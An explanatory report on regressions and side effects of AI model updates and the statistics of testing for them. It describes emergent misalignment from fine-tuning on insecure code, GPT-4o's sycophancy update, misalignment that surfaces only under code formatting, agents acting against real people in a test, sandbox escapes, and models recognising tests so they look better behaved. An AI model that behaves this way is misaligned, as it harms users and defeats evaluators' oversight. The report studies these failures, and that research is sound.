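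Each training example moves many of these weights slightly. Suppose a model has only three weights, a, b and c. Its readiness to praise a user's poem is measured by 2a + b, and its readiness to approve of a user's plan to quit a job by a + 3c. All three weights start at 1, so the scores are 3 and 4. The developer then trains the model to be warmer about poems. Training raises a to 1.2 and b to 1.1, since a counts twice in the poem score, and leaves c unchanged. The poem score rises to 3.5. The job score also depends on a, so it rises to 4.2, although no training example mentioned jobs.

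With a real model, the developer can measure how training changed the response to any particular prompt by running that prompt before and after, but it is hard to know which prompts to run.

Developers can't write a training example for every question, so they usually want lessons from a limited set to carry over to the rest. Unwanted side effects arise when those lessons also carry over to behaviour the developers didn't mean to change.

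### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a side effect of fine-tuning that was much larger than most researchers would have expected. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the set contained 6,000 programming tasks with answers that had security holes. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time.

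The training was meant to produce that behaviour. But Betley and colleagues also asked the model questions unrelated to programming, and about 20% of its answers were harmful or malicious, compared with 0% for the original model. These included proposals that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment", with "misalignment" meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

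*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes their control experiments. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. So neither programming exercises alone nor faulty code written for an innocent reason seems to cause it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result by training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers on the same subjects did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

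An update can have broad effects even when it changes few weights. Developers often freeze a model's weights and train only a small add-on called an adapter. Wang and colleagues cite experiments that produced emergent misalignment with about the smallest adapter possible, attached to a single block of weights.

Wang and colleagues investigated why training a model to give bad advice on one subject can make it misbehave on others. They compared the model's internal activity before and after training, and found a pattern that also responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Training it to give bad car advice may make it act more like a villain, which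 would also change its answers on unrelated subjects such as robbing banks.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this explanation. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning examples in the internal representations of the model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from the best-performing layer, so predictions for a single prompt would be weaker. Still, if they are right, a developer could forecast roughly where a side effect will appear, but a customer could not, because the forecast requires the model's weights and the training examples.

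Researchers also disagree about how easy the damage is to repair. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of it with fewer than 200 correct examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a smaller model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared.

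A repair can also hide the problem from a test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, so an evaluator would probably have passed it. When the researchers told the model to format its answers like code, the rate rose to 22.3%.

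Newer models may be more resistant to unintended changes. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples and scored the change in eight harmful behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, while the two newest models scored 0.079 and 0.001. The lowest score may partly reflect the method, because the adapters used for fine-tuning left some parts of that model unchanged. Domingues and colleagues also found that the eight questions most researchers use can miss a change. After training on insecure code, the models' average score on those questions was zero, even though discrimination had increased.

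Most of these experiments used deliberately bad examples, often in large quantities. They show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not how often ordinary updates have such effects.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An ordinary update to GPT-4o in April 2025 accidentally made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account.

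OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness regularly since its launch the previous May. In one stage of training for these updates, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

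Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them.

Before the release, OpenAI checked the new version in several ways:

- Its automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- A small group of users tried the new version in a comparison test and seemed to like it.
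- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.
- No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The company relied on good numbers despite a few people's unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

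The comparison test was a poor safeguard against this fault. The new reward signal had trained the model to win users' approval, and the test also measured their approval, so a flattering model could do well on both.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users widely reported flattery, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described reports that the model also supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

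In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it blamed the combination of changes, but called this an "early assessment". CrowdStrike eventually traced its failure to a single fault, but a week after the release OpenAI could not do the same, even though it had the weights and the training records.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It now promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

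The new evaluations should catch the same fault next time, but reducing sycophancy can have side effects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes dropping a correct answer because the user objects from correcting a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. Training a model not to do the first can also make it less likely to do the second, which users need.

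### Negative flips

The sycophantic GPT-4o affected so many people that the fault was hard to miss. Smaller losses can disappear inside a better average. Suppose that a supplier tests two versions of a model on 1,000 cases. The old version answers 900 correctly and the new one 920:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

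The new version fixed 60 of the old version's errors but got 40 cases wrong that the old version had handled correctly. Researchers call each of those 40 a negative flip. If all 40 are complaints written in Welsh, the bank's Welsh-language desk is worse off, even though the supplier can truthfully announce an overall improvement.

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the lost cases by all cases, which gives 40/1,000, or 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the old version had been wrong more often.

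In their 2023 study of toxic comments, Ma and colleagues found that 90% of the negative flips on discussions from GitHub were toxic discussions that the later model let through, although fewer than half of the discussions were toxic. A moderator would care more about these missed toxic discussions than about harmless comments wrongly flagged. In 63.8% of flips, a model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated trials, so most were not borderline cases, and a customer could not have protected itself by rechecking only the cases where the model's answers varied.

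The same update could also help one prompt and hurt another. Between the two snapshots that shared the name gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on general internet comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the instruction included two worked examples. A supplier could therefore test an update thoroughly with its own prompts and still miss how it affects a customer's.

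Newer models have the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used the same prompts to have successive models grade how well a passage answers a search query, then compared the grades with human ones. When they replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5, accuracy rose on both sets of queries, but 5.7% of judgements went from right to wrong. For the minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8, the figure was 2.3%.

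The change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini was much worse, at 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but it must be a share of all judgements, because their reported accuracy fell from 56% to 60% by more than 20 points, which is more than 28% of the older model's correct judgements. The newer model therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements the older one had got right. The same change of model raised accuracy when the prompt broke the grading into a series of questions.

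Human graders' opinions are a less firm standard than HMRC's formulas, and the test marks a grade as wrong even if it is only one step off. But a customer who had carefully tested the first prompt on GPT-4o Mini would have had little reason to expect such a fall from a newer model.

### The prime-number test

The best-known study of changing models shows how easily an evaluator can misread a result. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) summarises their findings as better performance on some tasks and worse on others. The result that drew most of the attention was GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime, which fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

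The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime, so a program that always printed "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always said "prime", while the June version nearly always said "not prime". On their evidence, neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and the update had only changed GPT-4's default answer.

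When Chen and colleagues added non-prime numbers to their test, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to work step by step when told to, which is again closer to a change in behaviour than to a loss of ability.

The criticism is important to a researcher asking whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but it matters less to a customer whose software depends on the old behaviour. The 2023 study also found that GPT-4 had changed how it formatted its code. A person could still read and use that code, but a program that ran it exactly as received might crash.

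### Attempts to keep the old answers

Developers can try to train a new version to keep the answers that the old one got right. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, did this for models fine-tuned for particular jobs, such as summarising conversations. They added an adapter to the new model and trained it to match the new version wherever the adapted model predicted the correct next token, and the old version wherever it did not. This reduced negative flips (answers that went from right to wrong) by up to 40%, for example in the update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. Most of the flips remained, and the method requires access to the weights of both versions.

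Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that a new version should keep some of the old one's mistakes if it can't correct them. People learn where a tool fails and work around those failures, but a new wrong answer can surprise them.

Preserving a model's old answers can make it harder for the model to learn new ones. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) found that a method which protected the categories an image recognition model already knew could leave it worse at categories added later. They had to add a second technique to compensate.

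Another approach is to keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of these errors in six updates to open models, and found none that worked for every task and update. On multiple-choice questions, the best sign was low confidence on the new model's part. For programming and harder mathematics, comparing the two versions often helped. In a trial that sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version, the best of three examples caught 29.4% of the negative flips (requests that the old version got right and the new one got wrong). It raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 programming problems. The other two examples brought no clear gain, because the old version failed some requests that the new one would have answered correctly. Many of the warning signs come from inside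 the model, so most API customers could not use them.

### What updates gain

Average accuracy rose in all six updates that Sheng and Lu studied, by 4 to 29 percentage points. Yu and colleagues found no such consistent trend, but they kept each prompt fixed, whereas customers who change models can rewrite their prompts. Updates also repair faults. OpenAI could remove the sycophantic version within days because it could change the model for everyone at once, and Anthropic could close a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 the same way.

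Refusing updates therefore has drawbacks too. When Yu and colleagues moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 6.7% of judgements went from right to wrong, compared with 21.8% when they moved back. In the 1,000-case example, a customer who returns to the old version recovers 40 correct answers and loses 60. This helps the Welsh-language desk but leaves most of the bank worse off.

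## How much testing shows that an update did no harm

A customer choosing between an old version and a new one has to rely on test scores, which vary by chance. A system that handles 90% of all complaints correctly may score 88% or 92% on the complaints in a particular test. The tester needs enough cases to tell a real drop from bad luck.

### A drop from 90% to 88%

Suppose the bank's system drafts an acceptable reply to 90% of complaints, and an update lowers this to 88%. If the bank gets 1,000 complaints a week, that means 20 more bad drafts a week. To find out whether the update made the drafts worse, the bank tests each version on a separate random sample of n complaints.

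Call the old version's true accuracy a and the new version's b. Statisticians call the typical size of a chance error the standard error. For the difference between the two measured accuracies, it is

√([a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ n)

With 1,000 complaints per version, this comes to 1.4 percentage points, so luck alone could easily hide a two-point drop or produce one.

The tester then sets two error rates. The significance level is how often the test may raise a false alarm when the versions are equally good. At the usual 5%, a difference counts only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Power is how often the test catches a drop that is really there. For 80% power, the true drop has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. The drop must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

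n = 2.8² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

So the bank needs about 3,800 complaints for each version, and it would still miss the drop one time in five. Detecting a one-point drop takes about 14,700, because the formula divides by the square of the drop. A tester who asks only whether the new version is worse can use a threshold of 1.64, which reduces the number needed for the original drop to about 3,000.

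### Giving both versions the same cases

The bank can save more than half of this work by giving both versions the same complaints. A hard complaint then counts against both, and only the cases where one version succeeds and the other fails show which is better. Let L be the share of cases that the new version loses (the negative flips) and G the share that it gains. The drop is L − G, and the formula becomes

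n = 7.84 × [L + G − (L − G)²] ÷ (L − G)²

If the new version loses 5% and gains 3%, the bank needs 7.84 × 0.0796 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,600 complaints.

Treating the flips as coin tosses gives the same answer. In 1,600 cases the bank would expect 80 losses and 48 gains, or 128 flips. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the bank would expect 64 losses, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. Eighty losses is 16 more than that, or about 2.8 standard deviations. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for language models.

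The reduction in test cases depends on how alike the versions are. If their successes were unrelated, the new version would fail 10.8% of cases that the old one passed and pass 8.8% that the old one failed, and the bank would again need 3,800 cases. A small repair probably leaves most answers unchanged, but a new model may not.

With only its original 500 complaints, the bank would detect the two-point drop about one time in three. A test that shows no significant drop is therefore weak evidence that nothing got worse. Reporting the range of changes consistent with the results is more informative. If 8% of the 500 answers changed, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the bank could say that accuracy had changed by no more than about 2.5 points either way. Narrowing that to half a point would take about 12,300 complaints.

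Apparent improvements call for the same caution. In the earlier example of a supplier's 1,000-case test, the new version passed 60 cases that the old one failed and failed 40 that the old one passed. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven 5.7% of the time, so the supplier's two-point improvement narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Large samples can reveal very small losses. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a copy that did part of its calculation at lower precision. On about 20,000 cases, their test detected a drop of 0.3 points. Evaluators who followed the common rule of thumb of ignoring any change under two points would have missed it.

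### Failures too rare to show up

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen, such as a draft that reveals another customer's account details. Suppose a system fails in a share p of runs. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean runs that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

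(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is the rule of three, which doctors use for complications nobody has seen yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a seminal 1983 discussion, which stressed that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero.

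Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. One popular set of harmful requests, AdvBench, has 520 prompts:

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 runs show no failure | Clean runs needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

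If a model passes every AdvBench prompt, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts.

These figures assume independent runs, but many test prompts are variations on one another, and a model that handles one will probably handle the rest. If prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then by Kaur's rough correction 30,000 runs give about as much information as 15,800 independent ones.

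The 30,000 clean runs also describe only the version that was tested. The formula does not connect the failure rate after an update to the rate before it, so a tester who wants to rely on the old runs has to assume a connection. For example, a tester who assumes that the new version fails at most twice as often as the old one can conclude, without any new runs, that it fails less than once in 5,000 runs. That assumption may be reasonable when the supplier has only made the servers faster. It is much harder to defend after further training, given how far the effects of training on insecure code spread. Without such an assumption, the tester has to repeat the 30,000 runs after every update, which comes to about 360,000 runs a year for 12 updates.

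The same arithmetic applies to conventional software. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on how many tests it takes to demonstrate a very small failure probability. But with conventional software, reading the code can justify keeping the old test results after an update.

Comparing two rare failure rates takes even more runs. Detecting that an update had doubled the rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 runs of each version, by the formula for separate samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically show no failures before or after fine-tuning, so nobody can tell whether the fine-tuning helped. It proposes shifting the model's probabilities towards the unsafe behaviour until failures become common, counting them, and working back to the real rate.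 This requires access to the probabilities, which customers often lack.

An attempt by skilled attackers can also provide more evidence about a model's safety than a prompt from a fixed list. Kaur imagines a red team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If its attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same if an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000. Kaur made up these percentages for illustration, and a real team would have to measure its own success rate on a model it already knew to be unsafe. Few teams publish such a figure.

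### Twenty measures and twelve updates a year

To catch losses like the one at the Welsh-language desk, a careful bank might check 20 measures after each of 12 updates a year, which makes 240 comparisons. Even if no update changes anything, about 5% of the comparisons will look significant, giving about 12 false alarms a year, roughly six apparent drops and six apparent gains. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at any given update is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

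The bank can demand stronger evidence. If it divides the 5% among the 20 measures, each gets a significance level of 0.25%, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. In the paired example, this raises the number of cases from about 1,600 to 3,000. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, the bank needs about 4,100 cases. Each measure needs that many relevant cases, so the Welsh measure needs that many complaints in Welsh, and a bank may not have them.

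It could also rerun any test that raises an alarm, using fresh cases. This would cut false alarms from 12 a year to fewer than one, but if each test catches a real drop 80% of the time, both would catch it only 64% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues suggest combining results from several benchmarks. Pooling all the cases works best when an update does a little damage everywhere, while looking for the single most significant drop works best when the damage is in one place, as with the Welsh complaints. The bank can't know in advance which kind of damage to expect, so their method runs both tests, along with a third that falls in between, and flags the model if any of them detects a drop. In theory this could triple the rate of false alarms, but in their simulations the increase was usually smaller.

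### Variation between runs

Some flips have nothing to do with the update. Kübler and colleagues retested an unchanged 8-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature zero, once with the same setup and three times with different hardware or software that should have made no difference. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of cases flipped.

Agents can vary more, because a small early difference may change the steps that follow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks ten times per setup, 60,000 attempts in all. Depending on the setup, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run ended with a broken program and the second with a correct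 repair.

With the typical amount of measured variation, a tester needs nine full runs of each version to detect a two-point change and 36 to detect a one-point change. On a test with 500 attempts per run, 36 runs means 18,000 attempts per version.

Repeated runs can make a small test much more sensitive, though. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a difference between two models must be about 11 points to count as significant if the tester treats their results as separate samples. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

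How much results vary between runs depends on the model and the task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 had mixed results on 16 of 32 test points, passing in some of five runs and failing in others. It is a mid-range model, chosen because it was likely to show variation. Large differences between systems can still show despite this variation. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds, but the top two agents and the bottom one ranked the same in every round.

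### The wording of the test

A test usually includes only one wording of each question. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, rephrased problems without changing the answers and gave them to eight open models. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original school mathematics problems but answered every version correctly for only 38.2% of the problems. Even a low error rate on each wording can produce a figure this low. A model that answered each of 20 wordings correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 right for just 36% of problems.

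Average losses are smaller. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made four kinds of change to multiple-choice questions, such as adding typos or paraphrasing, and recorded the worst result for each kind. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points on average and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.1. Typos and spacing lowered scores the most, by 6.5 and 9.3 points. The bank's customers make typos too, so if the bank tests an update only on tidy complaints, it could miss a loss larger than the two points it is looking for.

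### Graders that make mistakes

Many testers have another language model grade the replies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for what such a grader reports. If it passes a share s of the good answers and rejects a share t of the bad ones, then

graded accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

Suppose s is 95% and t is 80%. The old version, with a true accuracy of 90%, gets a graded score of 87.5%. The new one, with a true accuracy of 88%, gets 86.0%. The measured drop is 1.5 points instead of two, and with separate samples the bank needs about 8,000 complaints per version instead of 3,800.

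A bigger problem arises if the update also changes how easy the answers are to grade. Suppose the new version writes more persuasively, so the grader passes 97% of its good answers and rejects only 70% of its bad ones. Its graded score is then 89.0%, so the drop looks like an improvement. Fiedler found such a reversal on biology questions after correcting two models' scores with a single estimate of the grader's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to make these corrections using a sample that people have also graded. To be safe, the bank would need a new human-graded sample after each update that might change the style of the answers.

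Changing the grader's instructions can also change the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one AI grader and had it mark the same answers with each. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while the share for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 percentage points. A tester who rewords the instructions between two evaluations could easily mistake the effect for a change in the model being tested. The same could happen if the tester uses the grader through an alias and the supplier updates the model behind it.

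Graders that are ordinary programs make mistakes too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because either the checker rejected a good solution or the task was impossible to complete. The figure ranged from zero to 21.7% on individual benchmarks. They did not review recorded successes, but *Veritas* (2026) describes an official checker that passed a medical analysis after an auditor replaced the patients' survival times with random numbers.

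### What automated retesting can and can't do

For many purposes, computers can run the large number of tests needed. The bank has to collect 1,600 complaints and agree on what counts as a good reply only once. After that, it can keep the old version's graded answers, run the new version overnight, and count the flips. Kübler and colleagues have published a free script that applies their tests to the output of a widely used evaluation program. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows that merely detecting a change in a model can take even less work, though that doesn't reveal whether the change did harm.

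Testers can also drop questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 of these. The remaining questions still included 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model. This shortcut is riskier for an update that retrains the model. Most of the regressions that Ma and colleagues found were not borderline cases, so a test without the stable questions could have missed many of them.

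Retesting takes little work when each run is short, failures are fairly common, and a program can reliably check the answers. Payslips meet all three conditions, and so do many small programming tasks. Letters to upset customers don't meet the third, because somebody has to check the grader's judgments. If a person spent one minute on each of 30,000 letters, reading them would take 500 hours.

Automation also can't run tests that nobody has written, such as the sycophancy tests OpenAI lacked in April 2025. If the bank's supplier lets the model search the web, testing it on the old complaints won't show whether it relies on false claims from web pages. Tests built around what the old version could do are useful for detecting lost abilities but often miss new ones. This matters to a safety regulator because a new ability may be dangerous. A model that has just become able to help somebody make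 a weapon could still pass every test written for its predecessor.

People also change how they use a system as it improves. Staff who trusted the old version with routine refunds may give the new one fraud cases, which the 1,600 complaints don't include. Safety tests can differ just as much from everyday use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 requests from real chatbot users, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the requests. The test prompts may be closer to what attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attackers' prompts. However many prompts a model passes, testers can't use the result to put an upper limit on how often it fails on a different kind of request, unless they have some reason to think the model treats both kinds alike.

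## Testing before release: little time, and models that recognise tests

An outside evaluator who tests a model before release has to finish before the launch date, which the developer sets. By contrast, a bank can spend months testing a model that its supplier already sells.

### From access to report

Developers usually let evaluators send prompts through an API to one or more checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in training. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most outside evaluations have taken this form and have not included access to the systems in which the developer itself runs the model. If the developer supplies a version without the usual safeguards, the evaluator can better judge whether a model that refuses to plan a cyberattack is able to plan one.

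The evaluator then gives the model tasks to do. To test its hacking ability, for example, the evaluator puts it in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be cut off from real systems, and tells it to break into a practice target.

A model's first test score often understates its ability. Later researchers nearly doubled GPT-4's first score on the MATH benchmark. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the model's full ability by rewriting the instructions, adding tools, allowing more attempts and fixing the software that runs the test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the outside evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), lists this among the practices that developers' policies share. The work takes time, and an evaluator who stops early will tend to underestimate how dangerous a model is.

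At the end the evaluator reports to the developer. The public may see only a summary in the system card, a document that the developer publishes with a new model. In the opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, METR's testing gets one sentence, which states that the findings were consistent with Anthropic's own. (Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted customers.)

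### Days instead of weeks

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers had several months to test versions from different stages of training, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said that by July 2026 they were getting far less time, in some cases days instead of weeks.

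Testers also complained about their access to the model. Several of them often share a single connection with a cap on its use. Suppose an evaluator wants five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt takes the model two hours. That makes 1,000 hours of running time. If the cap allows ten attempts at once, a full round takes just over four days. An evaluator with a week has no time to repeat the round if the test harness turns out to have a bug.

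Harder tests also cost more. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal would have to bid against governments for details of these flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. The flaws would also become much less useful for testing once somebody published them, because later models could learn about them in training.

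Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Some laws now call for outside evaluation, but evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill still cannot easily demand more time for testing.

Axios does not report how many testers had only days or which developers they were testing for, and evaluators have an interest in asking for more access. The release dates do show how often evaluators have to start again. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated three weeks later, 22 September. Seven weeks after that, on 10 November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos was out. OpenAI released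 GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and its news page, *Safety*, lists GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

A developer can open one model to evaluators while it prepares to launch another, so the time between releases does not determine how long each model can be tested. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability, then ran more evaluations and published a second assessment, *Path to Astra*, on 1 September. But few outside groups have the necessary skills, and they may have to test several models at once.

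Evaluators can also lose time to accidents. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), AI agents with internet access acted against real people who were not involved in the test. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around 1 October. Anthropic published both of its September system cards during the pause. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the tighter controls it has since added may make some tests safer but less realistic.

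### When every model scores 95%

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum. If an old model solves 95 of 100 hacking tasks and its successor solves 97, the successor may be slightly better, or capable of much harder attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. Many frontier models now score this highly on routine cybersecurity tests, and Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking".

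Saturation is a particular problem for safety tests because evaluators often use them to show that a model *can't* do something. Once a model passes, the evaluator needs a harder test or has to accept that the model has the ability. Developers increasingly accept it. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help somebody with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not as able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

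If a model has a dangerous ability, its successor probably will too, so the developer can assume the ability is there and spend the available time testing the safeguards. A finding that a model *lacks* an ability is much more likely to be wrong about the next version.

A model can also score highly because it was trained on the test, which Karbasi suspects has happened when every model reaches 95%. This makes comparisons between versions unreliable, since the newer model may have been trained on a test that its predecessor had not seen. Evaluators can keep their questions private, but then others can't easily check the results.

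### Models that recognise a test

Training on test material makes a model look more capable than it is. Test recognition, a model's ability to infer that it is being tested, can also make it look better behaved than it is. This widens the evaluation gap, and adding more questions of the same kind won't fix the problem.

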